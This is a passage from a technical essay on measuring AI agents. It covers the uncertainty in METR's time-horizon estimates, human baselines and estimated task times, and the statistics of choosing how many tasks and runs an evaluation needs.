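In this formula, t is the human time for a task, h is the agent's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = 0.5. When t equals h, the bracket is zero, so the predicted chance of success is 50%. If all the human times double, h has to double to give the same predictions, so an error that multiplies every human time by the same factor also multiplies every agent's horizon by that factor.

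METR's original estimates treat each human time as exact. A reanalysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, did the same because its author lacked some of the raw data, and it warned that this made its intervals too narrow. A later post on the forum LessWrong, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), accounts for uncertainty from failed attempts, the small number of attempts per task, and tasks that nobody completed.

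The doubling time of the horizons, which measures the rate of progress, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Including the uncertainty in human times widened the confidence intervals of individual horizons by 14%, which is modest given how wide they already were.

The horizons were less stable. Counting failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. For Claude Opus 4.5, an increase of that size would bring METR's estimate from 320 minutes to between about 410 and 470. Correcting a modelling mistake had a smaller effect, lowering recent models' horizons by up to 20% (METR, 2026).

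ErnestScribbler also tested the effect of an error shared by all the baseliners. If everyone METR hired were slower or faster than the intended population by the typical difference between two people's times, the horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon could then be anywhere from about 140 to 740 minutes. METR's confidence interval reaches almost as high, but adding more tasks would narrow that interval without reducing this error.

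Someone forecasting AI progress can tolerate such an error much better than someone who needs an absolute figure. A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, so with one doubling every seven months, it would shift the date at which agents reach a given horizon by about eight months. An error in the doubling time would matter more. Starting from the o1 model's horizon of 39 minutes, Kwa and colleagues calculated that halving the horizon would delay agents reaching a one-month horizon by 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time would delay it by 4.8 years.

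The trend is reliable only if the error is about the same for short and long tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger baseliners had worked on the harder tasks. Suppose the recorded times are right for one-hour tasks, but tasks recorded as 16 hours would take the same people 32 hours. If agents progress from the one-hour tasks to the longer ones in 28 months, their horizon seems to have doubled four times, or once every seven months, when it has actually doubled five times, or once every 5.6 months. METR argues in its note on limitations that such errors would have little effect on the long-run trend because its tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length. That argument is weaker for changes in the trend over a year or two, which depend on a much narrower range of long tasks, most of which have estimated rather than measured times.

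### How many baselines to buy

The factor of 2.3 also helps decide how many people should attempt each task. Suppose it means that about two thirds of people's times on a task typically fall within a factor of 2.3 of their geometric mean. The standard deviation of the log times is then ln 2.3, or 0.83. With two successful baselines, the standard error is 0.83/√2, or 0.59. Since e^0.59 is 1.8, two baselines typically estimate the task's time to within a factor of about 1.8.

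That is imprecise for a single task. If two people take four hours on average, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.3 to 13 hours, even if the spread is known exactly. But evaluators usually want an average over many tasks, where independent errors partly cancel. Over 50 tasks, the standard error shrinks by a further factor of √50, to about 0.08, so the typical error in the average is 8.7%.

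| Successful baselines per task | Typical error for one task | Typical error for the average of 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | factor of 2.3 | 12.5% |
| 2 | factor of 1.8 | 8.7% |
| 4 | factor of 1.5 | 6.1% |
| 8 | factor of 1.3 | 4.3% |

Averaging helps less in practice, because a time horizon depends most on the tasks whose lengths are close to it. If only ten tasks largely determine the estimate, two baselines on each leave an error of about 20%, which is still small compared with a shared error of a factor of 2.3.

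One or two successful baselines per task are therefore usually enough to estimate a time horizon, and further money is better spent elsewhere. In the worked example, going from two baselines to four on the 32-hour tasks would cost another $480,000 and reduce the error in the average from 8.7% to 6.1%. If the evaluator already has more tasks than baselines, spreading 100 baselines over 100 tasks gives the same error from human times as running two on each of 50 tasks, and reduces the error from the choice of tasks. On ten-minute tasks, a baseline costs $25, so the evaluator can easily afford eight per task.

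These numbers count only successful attempts. At METR's overall success rate of 62%, getting two usable times takes a little over three attempts on average. At the 22% success rate for 16-hour tasks, it takes about nine. An evaluator who pays for only two attempts per task will often have no usable time for the hardest tasks and will have to estimate it.

The calculation also assumes that different people attempt different tasks. Suppose the spread exists because some people are faster at everything. If the same two programmers do all 50 tasks, the error in the estimate stays at a factor of 1.8, and giving them more tasks would not reduce it. If ten programmers share the 100 attempts equally, the error falls to about 1.3. Hiring more people for fewer tasks each therefore makes the estimate more precise, but it raises recruitment costs.

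To find out whether a whole pool of contractors is slow, an evaluator has to test some people from the group the baseline is meant to represent, because adding contractors from the same pool won't show it. The evaluator could have a maintainer attempt each of ten tasks once and compare the results with the two contractor times already collected for each task. If the spread of 2.3 applies to both groups, this would estimate the ratio between them to within a factor of about 1.4, which is precise enough to detect a gap of five to 18 times.

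Some purposes require many human baselines on the same task. An evaluator who says that an agent completed "an eight-hour task" relies on the time estimate for that task alone, and averaging over other tasks cannot improve it. Setting a pass mark from people's scores also takes several human attempts per task, because every agent run on that task is judged against the same mark. If the mark is too high by chance, repeating the agent's runs will not correct the misleading failure rate.

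Score baselines need fewer attempts per task than thresholds do if the evaluator compares averages over the whole task set. A hundred independent attempts give an average with a standard error of about five percentage points, the same as for an agent. With only two attempts per task, though, they give a very poor estimate of people's success rate on any single task, because the measured rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

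### What evaluators should report

A reader can't choose between these interpretations unless the evaluator says who took part and under what conditions. Kang and colleagues checked how often such details were reported in 101 papers that introduced benchmarks for questions about images. About half the papers (51.5%) had no human baseline. Another 27.7% gave a human score but not the number of participants, and about one in five gave both. Only one paper stated a time limit, and only one gave the screen resolution. As Kang and colleagues point out, poor documentation doesn't prove that the studies themselves were careless, but readers can't tell which ones were careful.

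Their audit concerns image questions, but researchers have found similar gaps elsewhere. In 2025, Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines for AI models and concluded that existing methods were neither rigorous nor well documented enough to compare people and AI reliably. They published a checklist for designing, running and reporting baselines. STREAM, a 2025 standard for reporting AI developers' evaluations of chemical and biological risks, includes human baselines among the things developers should disclose.

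The evidence above suggests that a report on a human baseline for agent evaluation most needs to give the number of people as well as the number of attempts, how the evaluator recruited the people, and how well they knew the material. It should also give the time limit, the permitted tools and the pay scheme, including any reward for speed. It should state how many attempts failed and what the evaluator did with them, since that choice alone changed METR's time horizons by 28% to 47%.

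Kwa and colleagues disclose most of this, and their openness about the pay scheme is why outsiders can argue about the 1.5-hour human horizon at all. But a summary isn't enough to check everything. ErnestScribbler had to ask METR for more data to test whether stronger people had attempted the harder tasks. A table with one row per attempt, listing the task, the time, the result and an anonymous code for the person, would let others run that test. Publishing it would take almost no work compared with the 2,529 hours behind it.

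## Replacing measured human times with estimates

Evaluators often have no usable human time for their hardest tasks because too few people finish them. They can fill the gap with an estimate, which takes someone minutes instead of days. The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. Measuring human times on long tasks costs too much.
2. Experts can judge closely enough how long a task takes people.
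3. Their errors fall in both directions and cancel out over many tasks.

If all three hold, an evaluator can estimate most human times and lose little. METR already relies heavily on estimates, as figures from Kwa and colleagues, METR, and Nguyen and Fithian show.

| Task set | Tasks | Without a usable measured time |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 study, all tasks | 169 | 21 (12%) |
| Time Horizon 1.1, all tasks | 228 | about 66 (29%) |
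| 2025 study, eight hours or more | 14 | 8 (57%) |
| Time Horizon 1.1, eight hours or more | 31 | 26 (84%) |

Between the two versions, the number of long tasks with measured times fell from six to five.

### Can evaluators afford to measure long tasks?

METR spent over $150,000 on baselines for the 2025 study, according to one of the study's authors in the comments on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*. The METR author wanted baselines for every task, but expected METR to adopt a different way of assessing risk before it got them.

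Measuring the missing human times in Time Horizon 1.1 would cost several times as much. Suppose each of the 26 unmeasured tasks takes 16 hours. Baseliners succeeded in 22% of their attempts at tasks of that length, so two successes per task would take about 145 hours of attempts and cost about $22,000 at $150 an hour. All 26 tasks would cost roughly $570,000 and take about 3,800 hours, compared with 2,529 hours for all the baselines in the 2025 study.

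Few university groups could pay that, but METR, which has commitments of around $71 million, could. For tasks of a day or two, METR's main difficulty is probably finding enough people who can finish them. Cost becomes a stronger reason to use estimates as tasks get longer. One attempt at a task that takes a working month, or 167 hours, costs about $25,000 in wages. Two attempts at each of 50 such tasks would cost $2.5 million, even if every attempt succeeded.

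### How accurate are the estimates?

Time estimates can only be checked against tasks that people have completed. Anthropic tested estimates on software tasks from JIRA, a program that companies use to track work. METR (2026), in a February note on estimating human time from transcripts, cites a correlation of 0.67 between people's estimates and actual times on a logarithmic scale. The estimates therefore accounted for about 45% of the variation in log time (0.67 squared). The correlation would not detect an error shared by all the estimates, because doubling every estimate would leave it unchanged.

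Whether an expert's estimate is too high or too low probably depends on who the expert imagines doing the task. Someone who knows a project well may underestimate how long an outsider would take, since METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on the same problems.

When an expert guess isn't good enough, METR sometimes uses the time from a quality-check run, in which someone attempts the task to make sure it works. This time is measured, but it comes from only one person, and ErnestScribbler's analysis of METR's baseliners suggests that two people's times typically differ by a factor of 2.3. A tester who has discussed the task with its author may also finish sooner than someone who hasn't.

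The way evaluators pay testers can inflate the time estimate instead. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper* is by a contributor who had to recruit and manage a tester for a task, and both of them earned more if the tester reported more hours. No baseliner completed the task, so the tester's report became METR's main source for how long it takes. The contributor says both were honest but remains uneasy about the incentive. METR's data also lists the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10. Even if the two versions take the same time, at least one of those figures is wrong by a factor of 1.3 or more. Recording testers' screens, as METR does with baseliners, would make exaggeration much harder.

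Asking annotators for a rough range is cheaper still. The annotators of SWE-bench Verified sorted its 500 problems by how long each would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code. They used four bands: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, and over four hours. If the annotators chose the right band, treating every problem in the one-to-four-hour band as a two-hour task introduces an error of at most a factor of two. The lowest band is less precise, because a one-minute repair and a 14-minute repair get the same label.

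The bands may also make AI progress look too fast. Kwa and colleagues found that agents' time horizons on SWE-bench Verified doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. One possible explanation they offer is that the annotators underestimated contractors' times most on the easiest problems. Suppose that over 280 days agents progress from problems labelled five minutes to problems labelled 80 minutes. Their horizon seems to have doubled four times, or once every 70 days. If contractors would need 40 minutes for the easy problems and 160 for the hard ones, it has doubled only twice, or once every 140 days. Errors of this size would explain almost the whole gap.

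Records of past work are an unreliable measure of how long a task takes a human. A company's issue tracker shows when each job opened and closed, but that interval includes nights, meetings and other jobs, so it is usually too long. Logged working hours avoid this problem but generally come from people who know the code, so they are too short for an outsider. Recent records may also include work done with AI help. The amount of code people produce is also a weak guide to their time. In METR's February note, the number of lines one staff member committed each day explained about 46% of the variation in a model's estimates of how long the day's work would have taken without AI. Adding the number of issues explained almost nothing more.

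### Asking a language model for the time

METR's note is mainly about those model estimates. It explores whether transcripts could replace expensive studies of how much AI speeds people up, using 5,305 transcripts of seven METR staff members working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. GPT-4o summarised the agent's actions but kept the code changes. GPT-5 then estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would need to produce the same successful results without AI. Its instructions were to count failed and abandoned work as zero.

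In a comparison with 34 human estimates, GPT-5's time estimates were within a factor of two to three on average, with a correlation of 0.83 on a log scale. Four staff members had made 26 of the human estimates for their own transcripts, and another had made the other eight from the finished code changes and issue descriptions. GPT-5 usually gave the longer time, partly because it tended to count a task as successful if the user left without complaining.

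The 0.83 can't be compared directly with the 0.67 for people on JIRA jobs. METR's staff were also estimating, so the 0.83 measures how well two sets of estimates agree. Both sets might be wrong in the same way, for example if people and models both overestimate how long code-heavy jobs take.

This method is also hard to apply to tasks that no one has solved, which is where evaluators most need it. GPT-5 had access to the code that solved the problem, but an unsolved task has no such transcript, so a model would have only the task description. In Anthropic's test on JIRA jobs, Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimates had a correlation of only 0.46 to 0.48. Newer models may do better.

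Epoch AI used model estimates to study how much work went into Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It described the estimates as noisy, so it took the median and sorted the results into broad groups. This is a sensible way to tell an hour's work from a week's. But taking the median removes only some of the noise, and if the model tends to overestimate, the median will be too high as well.

### Do the errors cancel out?

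Averaging over 50 tasks would shrink independent errors of a factor of three in the time estimates to about 17%. But a time horizon isn't a simple average, and even random errors can bias it.

Suppose the true lengths of the tasks in a set centre on 30 minutes, with a typical spread of a factor of ten either way, and the estimates are typically off by a factor of two. Some tasks labelled 16 hours are overestimated eight-hour tasks, and others are underestimated 32-hour tasks. The set contains more eight-hour tasks than 32-hour tasks, so overestimates are more common among them. If the logarithms of the lengths and errors follow bell curves, the typical true length of tasks labelled 16 hours is 12 hours. An agent that solves half of them therefore has a true horizon of 12 hours, and adding more similar tasks won't correct the error.

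METR estimated in March 2026 that correcting for noise in task lengths might lower the 50% horizons of leading models by about 30%, with a range of 0% to 60%. Correcting for failed human attempts had the opposite effect in ErnestScribbler's analysis, raising horizons by 28% to 47%. The two corrections may partly offset each other.

Noise in the estimates also makes short and long tasks look more alike, which flattens the curve of success against task length. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average slope of about 0.6 per doubling of task length on METR's original tasks. At that slope, the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon. If noisy estimates reduced the slope to 0.5, the 80% horizon would be about a seventh of the 50% horizon, so an agent could look less reliable only because the task times were less accurate.

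The same METR study includes a simple check for this problem. It drops a benchmark from the main analysis if, for more than half of the models, doubling the task length multiplies the odds of failure by less than 1.28 (a slope below 0.25). An evaluator can apply this rule to estimated times without paying for new runs. The rule would catch estimates that were mostly noise but miss an error that doubled every estimate, because the slope would stay the same.

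An error that grows with task length is more harmful to a forecast. The contributor to HCAST argues that METR's measured times, which are mostly for easier tasks, tend to be too short, while its estimated times, which are mostly for harder ones, may be too long. Together, these errors would make progress look faster than it is. But METR's trend barely changed when the contributor recalculated it without any of the tasks that had estimated times.

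That result is reassuring about the 2025 study, but it may depend on how weak the agents were at the time. If the steepness of the curve stays fixed and all tasks count equally, the share of a small error in one task's log time that passes into the agent's log horizon is

share = p(1 − p) / Σ p(1 − p)

where p is the agent's predicted chance of success on that task and the sum covers all the tasks. For a task with a 50% chance of success, p(1 − p) is 0.25. For one with a 1% chance, it is about 0.01. A wrong time therefore matters about 25 times as much when the task is near the agent's horizon as when the agent almost always fails it. As the contributor suggests, the estimates may have had little effect because agents rarely solved those tasks.

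Agents have since reached the tasks with estimated times. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports METR's estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally, partly because there are few very long tasks and their human times are more often guesses. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with this set of tasks.

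The trend also became steeper when METR moved to Time Horizon 1.1. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. The contributor's argument predicts this, but the change is weak evidence for it because METR also added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, including 26 with new human time estimates. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

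### Longer tasks in November 2026

The suite that Kinniment and colleagues used in November 2026 adds, according to Newsroom America, more open-ended tasks and tasks with estimated human times far longer than those in the original suite. METR's report has one appendix on difficulty estimation and baselining, another on diagnostics for time horizons, and a separate section on robustness checks.

If agents fail more often on tasks with longer estimated times, the estimates probably put the tasks in roughly the right order. But agents' results can't confirm the times themselves, because the same pattern would appear whether a task estimated at 100 hours took people 100 hours or 50. Only people's attempts, or good records of very similar work, can show how long the task takes people.

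### Inferring difficulty from agents' results

Evaluators can avoid guessing human times altogether by inferring difficulty from how agents perform. Item response theory is a family of statistical models, developed for tests taken by people, that infer the difficulty of tasks and the ability of test-takers together. The simplest version, the Rasch model, can be written as

log(p/(1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

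where p is an agent's chance of solving a task. Suppose one agent solves task A in 73% of its runs and task B in 27%. Its log odds are 1 on task A and −1 on task B, so B is two units harder. A weaker agent that solves A half the time should then solve B about 12% of the time. With many agents and tasks, a computer finds the abilities and difficulties that make the whole table of results most likely.

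Estimating a task's difficulty from agents' results costs almost nothing because the evaluator needs to run the agents anyway. But if every agent fails a task, the evaluator knows only that it is harder than the tasks they can do, and can't estimate how much harder until at least one agent starts to solve it.

In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian used a version of this model to find the flat stretch in METR's data, between two and 30 minutes of human time, where longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI. Their model estimates a task's difficulty from its human time, then adjusts the estimate to fit the AI systems' results. It also allows for similarities between tasks in the same family, such as variations on one problem. The resulting curve of difficulty against human time can bend, whereas METR's method assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time.

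Nguyen and Fithian then tested the curve and the straight line on families of tasks left out of the fitting. The curve predicted success better on all 12 of their measures, although for most individual AI systems the difference could not be distinguished from zero. The improvement was largest for systems with horizons of two to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. For some of them, the new horizon fell outside METR's 95% confidence interval, while the two methods gave nearly the same results for the strongest systems.

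The flat stretch therefore affects estimates of past AI progress more than the horizons of the latest models. But there could be another flat stretch among longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the straight line continues beyond the 30 hours that METR's longest tasks take. If it doesn't, adding far longer tasks could make horizons jump without a matching jump in ability.

The flat stretch is also a problem for *BRIDGE* (2026), which predicts human completion times from models' performance to avoid a separate study of people for each new benchmark. A METR task in the flat stretch is about equally difficult for AI whether it takes a person two minutes or 30, so agents' results alone can't distinguish between those times.

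### What is lost without human times

An evaluator can report agents' abilities from the Rasch model without converting them into human time. Nguyen and Fithian rescaled the abilities from their model with two numbers, a starting point and a rate, and the results were almost identical to METR's published horizons, with an R² of 0.996, where 1 would be a perfect match.

This suggests that the shape of METR's trend depends mostly on which agents solve which tasks and less on exact human times. But the model still used human times as a starting point for each task's difficulty, and the rescaling relied on METR's horizons, so the result doesn't prove that human times are unnecessary. Nguyen and Fithian also tried a version that inferred difficulty from the agents' results first and added human times only afterwards, and it predicted success nearly as well.

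*A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) combines results from many benchmarks into a single measure of capability. This measure can include tests that nobody has timed people on, and it remains useful after models master one of them. But a score on this scale means little by itself, while a two-hour time horizon gives even a newcomer a rough idea of what an agent can do.

Claims about the speed of progress also depend on the unit. Suppose four successive agents have abilities of 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a Rasch scale, so progress looks steady. If the evaluator reports e raised to the power of each ability, the scores are 2.7, 7.4, 20 and 55, and progress looks exponential. Both scales rank the agents in the same order and lead to the same predictions, so an evaluator can't tell from the results which one is right. With human times, "doubling" at least has a definite meaning,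 because four hours is twice as long as two.

A doubling of the time horizon isn't necessarily a doubling of ability. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Lewis (2026) argues that no existing measure of AI capability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement. The flat stretch in METR's data supports this, because a tenfold increase in human time can represent a small or a large increase in difficulty.

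Rankings depend much less on the choice of unit than time horizons do. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared two formulas relating models' success to human time on a collection of mathematical programming problems, and both formulas ranked the models in nearly the same order. The horizons depended on the human baseline and the type of task. Someone who only wants to know which of two agents is better can therefore use rough estimates of human times, or none.

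A government that wants to know whether an agent can do a week of a professional hacker's work still needs results expressed in human time, but it doesn't need a measured time for every task. If ability is linear in the logarithm of human time, an evaluator needs only the line's slope and intercept to convert between them, and could estimate both from a modest number of well-measured tasks. Some of those tasks would have to take a person about a week, because a line fitted to shorter tasks may not continue that far.

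## How many runs per task are needed

The time people take on a task, measured or estimated, shows how hard it is for them. The evaluator still has to find out how often the agent solves it, and one run gives only a pass or a fail. The number of repeats worth paying for depends on whether the score should hold for other tasks of the same kind and whether it will be compared with another agent's score on the same tasks.

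### Between-task and within-task variance

Suppose an evaluator runs an agent k times on each of T tasks and averages the results. Each task has a true success rate p, the share of runs the agent would pass if it repeated the task indefinitely. The between-task variance is the variance of p across tasks. The result of a single run on a task has variance p(1 − p), and the within-task variance is the average of p(1 − p) over all tasks.

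Averaging k runs of a task divides its within-task variance by k but does nothing to p. Averaging over T independent tasks then divides both parts by T. As Miller shows, the two parts simply add up:

variance of the score = between-task variance / T + within-task variance / (T × k)

More tasks shrink both terms, while more runs shrink only the second.

If an agent's success rate is 95% on 40 of 100 tasks, 50% on another 30 and 5% on the last 30, its average score is 54.5%. The between-task variance is the average of p² minus the square of the average p, where p is the success rate on each task, or 0.437 − 0.297 = 0.140. The within-task variance is the average of p(1 − p), or 0.4 × 0.0475 + 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.0475 = 0.108. With one run per task, the standard error is √((0.140 + 0.108)/100), or 5.0 percentage points.

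| Runs per task | Standard error for tasks of this kind | Standard error for these 100 tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 points | 3.3 points |
| 2 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 4.1 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 3.9 | 1.2 |
| Unlimited | 3.7 | 0 |

The middle column treats the 100 tasks as a sample. Another evaluator who wrote 100 similar tasks might include more easy ones, and repeating runs on the first set can't show how much the results would differ on the second. The standard error therefore never falls below 3.7 points. The right-hand column leaves out the between-task term because it treats the tasks as fixed, which suits a company that wants to automate exactly these 100 jobs.

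Most evaluators need the middle column. Wang (2025) argues in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that people usually care about the underlying ability, not the particular questions. Exceptions include a driving theory test with a published list of questions and a set of famous open problems. Otherwise, going from one run to eight reduces the standard error by about a fifth at eight times the running cost. Using the same 800 runs on 800 different tasks would reduce it to 1.8 points.

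### The best number of runs for a fixed budget

Those 800 tasks would have to exist, and the worked example showed that creating a task can cost far more than running it. Let c be the cost of a new task, including its human baselines, and r the cost of a run. A budget M then pays for T = M/(c + kr) tasks. Writing b for the between-task variance and w for the within-task variance, the variance of the score is

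(b + w/k) × (c + kr) / M

Multiplied out, the top line is bc + wr + bkr + wc/k. Only the last two terms depend on k. One grows with k and the other shrinks, and their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

best k = √((c/r) × (w/b))

In the worked example, a ten-minute task costs $1,275 to create and baseline, and each run costs $2. With the variances above, w/b is 0.77, so the best number of runs is √(1,275/2 × 0.77), or about 22. Reading one transcript in ten adds $3.75 to the average cost of a run and lowers the best number to 13. A 32-hour task costs $15,600 and each run costs $466 including grading, so the best number is about five.

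The standard error barely rises if the number of runs per task is a little off the optimum. On the ten-minute tasks, eight runs per task give a standard error less than 2% higher than 22 runs do for the same total budget. With one run per task, it is 29% higher than with 22.

When good tasks are already available for free, the formula gives less than one run per task, so the evaluator should run each task once and use as many tasks as possible, repeating runs only after using them all. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), a study of code generation, measured a w/b of 0.28 on its benchmark. At that ratio, repetition is worthwhile when a new problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as a run, and five runs per problem are optimal when it costs about 88 times as much.

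An evaluator who runs every task once cannot calculate w/b. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each. If all five runs of every task agree, one run per task would have given the same score, but the evaluator can only learn this by paying for some repeat runs.

Two runs per task are enough for a first estimate of the within-task and between-task variance. If an agent passes a task with probability p, two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the within-task variance. Half the share of tasks with split results therefore estimates the average within-task variance. In the example, about 22 of the 100 tasks would have split results. The total variance is the average score times one minus the average score, and subtracting the within-task variance from it gives the between-task variance.

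Giving every task the same number of runs is slightly wasteful, since results are noisier on a task the agent passes half the time than on one it nearly always passes. Neyman allocation, the classical solution, gives each task runs in proportion to the standard deviation of its outcomes, √(p(1 − p)). With 800 runs in the example, each 50% task gets about 13 runs and each of the others gets six. This lowers the standard error for these 100 tasks from 1.16 points to 1.07, a reduction that would take 18% more runs under equal allocation. But nobody knows the success rates beforehand, and *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) points out that learning them uses up the budget the method is supposed to save. The gain is also negligible for conclusions about similar tasks beyond these 100, because the variance between tasks stays the same.

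### How noisy agents are in practice

Bjarnason and colleagues made the largest measurement of run-to-run noise in coding agents. They tested 12 combinations of three models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings, running each ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Depending on the combination, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The standard deviation of a single score ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. The standard deviation is the better measure of the noise, because the gap between best and worst grows with the number of runs.

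These figures allow a rough estimate of w/b for agents. DeepSWE-preview with the R2E-Gym scaffold had an average score of 34.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The within-task variance is about 500 × 0.015², or 0.11, and the total variance is 0.344 × 0.656, or 0.23, so about half the variance lies within tasks. Devstral-2 with a simpler scaffold averaged 63.5%, and about a quarter of its variance lies within tasks. On 32-hour tasks at the prices above, six runs per task would be best for the first agent and three for the second.

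A standard deviation calculated from ten overall scores is imprecise. Wang recommends calculating the variance of each task's results and averaging the variances instead. In a simulation with 100 tasks and five runs, the estimate based on overall scores had about 500 times the variance of the one based on individual tasks.

An agent's average score can stay nearly the same across runs while its results on individual tasks change. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one configuration of the model GLM-5.1 five times on 32 coding test points. Its overall quality index had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 100, yet the agent passed 15 of the points every time, failed one every time and got mixed results on the other 16. *AgentLens* chose a mid-range model to expose such instability, so a much stronger or weaker model would probably have fewer mixed results. On an expense-claim task in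 *SaaS-Bench*, an agent built on Qwen scored 0.80 in its first run and 0.10 in its third. An agent built on Doubao scored 0.10 in all three, so the third run alone would have made the two look equally bad.

Turning down the temperature, the setting for how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words, doesn't work well as a way to remove this noise. At temperature zero, a model should always pick the most likely next word, but rounding differences in the computer's arithmetic still change some choices. In one pair of runs that Bjarnason and colleagues describe, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens and then differed by a few words. One run searched a single file and broke the program, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task. Across their experiments, the standard deviation at temperature zero was still between 1.0 and 1.8 points.

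A lower temperature can also change what the evaluator is measuring. With the simpler scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at its usual temperature but only 20.4% at temperature zero. Even if the average stays the same, Miller shows that lowering the temperature may only shift variance from within tasks to between tasks. Suppose an agent's success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and that at temperature zero it always passes the tasks it used to pass more than half the time and always fails the rest. The within-task variance disappears, but the between-task variance triples from 1/12 to 1/4. With one run per task, the total variance is unchanged, and repeated runs can no longer reduce it.

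### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

Repeats are far more useful when an evaluator wants to know which of two agents is better. If both attempt the same tasks, an unusually hard set lowers both scores, and most of the between-task variance cancels out. The evaluator subtracts one agent's result from the other's on each task and then averages the differences. The variance of that average is

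(variance of the true differences + within-task variance of A / k + within-task variance of B / k) / T

Agent A is the agent from the example. Agent B matches it on the easy and hard tasks but solves the middle 30 tasks 70% of the time instead of 50%, so its average is six points higher. The table gives the standard error of the measured difference.

| | One run per task | Eight runs per task |
|---|---|---|
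| Each agent gets its own 100 tasks | 7.0 points | 5.5 points |
| Both agents get the same 100 tasks | 4.6 | 1.8 |

With eight runs on shared tasks, the difference is more than three standard errors, which is very unlikely to be chance. Eight runs on separate tasks still leave a standard error nearly as large as the difference, and sharing tasks without repeating runs would not have been enough either.

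Wang found the same pattern in real results. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, two models that each solve about half the problems must differ by 11 points before an unpaired comparison of single runs is statistically significant. Either pairing or averaging over many runs reduces this to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4. Across many benchmarks, run noise was usually larger than the task noise that remained after pairing. Most of those benchmarks test question answering or short programs, but the largest gap came from an agent benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. When Wang used it to compare two versions of a model still in training, run noise was about six times the remaining task noise.

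According to Wang, the standard error of the paired difference between two agents is about the same as the standard error of one agent's score when using single runs, so readers can check a published comparison from only the score and the number of tasks. On 500 tasks with scores near 50%, the standard error is about 2.2 points, so a lead of less than two standard errors, or about 4.4 points, could easily be chance.

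Miller rearranges the variance formula to calculate how many tasks a comparison needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d at the 5% significance level, the number of tasks is 7.85 times the bracket above, divided by d². Detecting B's six-point lead would take about 465 tasks with one run each, or about 75 tasks with eight runs each. The second plan needs 600 runs per agent instead of 465, but the evaluator has to create 390 fewer tasks.

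The calculation by Bjarnason and colleagues accounts only for variation between runs. At their median standard deviation, detecting a two-point improvement takes nine runs of each agent on the whole benchmark, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36. These numbers apply if the evaluator cares only about these 500 tasks. For a conclusion about similar tasks, variation between tasks also matters. Suppose the gap between the agents' true success rates on each task is 20 points above or below the average gap. Even with unlimited runs, the smallest difference the evaluator could reliably detect would be 2.8 × 0.2/√500, or 2.5 points.

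### Related tasks count for less

All of these formulas assume that the tasks are independent. Many benchmarks contain groups of related ones, such as several problems from the same software project, and an agent that understands the project will tend to do well on all of them. Statisticians call such a group a cluster. If every cluster has m tasks, the variance of the score grows by a factor known as the design effect:

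design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance that lies between clusters. The m tasks give as much information as m independent tasks if ρ is zero, but only as much as a single task if ρ is one.

Ignoring clusters of related questions can make a result look much more precise than it is. Miller analysed DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and found that accounting for shared passages tripled the standard error. On another reading test, RACE-H, the same correction increased it by only 10%.

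*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested how well the design effect predicts real results. On school maths problems built from templates, scores from 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when they all came from ten. Clustering was much weaker in SWE-bench Verified, where the 500 tasks come from 12 software projects and ρ was only about 0.04. Drawing 40 tasks from just two projects still raised the standard deviation by a quarter, making the score about as precise as one from 26 randomly chosen tasks.

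Variants of an existing task are cheap to write because they reuse much of the original, but for the same reason they may add little new information. An evaluator who uses the low price of a variant in the formula for the best k should also divide the number of tasks by the design effect.

With very few clusters, the evaluator can't correct the problem from the new agent's results alone. In Qiu's experiment, 95% intervals calculated by resampling whole projects contained the true score only 53% of the time with two projects, and never with one. Estimating ρ from earlier agents' results on the same benchmark restored the share of intervals containing the true score to about 94%. Results from as few as three earlier agents were enough to plan the evaluation of a typical new one.

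Repeated runs of one task are also a cluster. In the example, ρ is 0.140/(0.140 + 0.108), or 0.56, and with eight runs per task the design effect is 4.9. The 800 runs are therefore equivalent to about 162 independent ones. Using 800 in the ordinary formula gives a standard error of 1.8 points instead of the correct 3.9.

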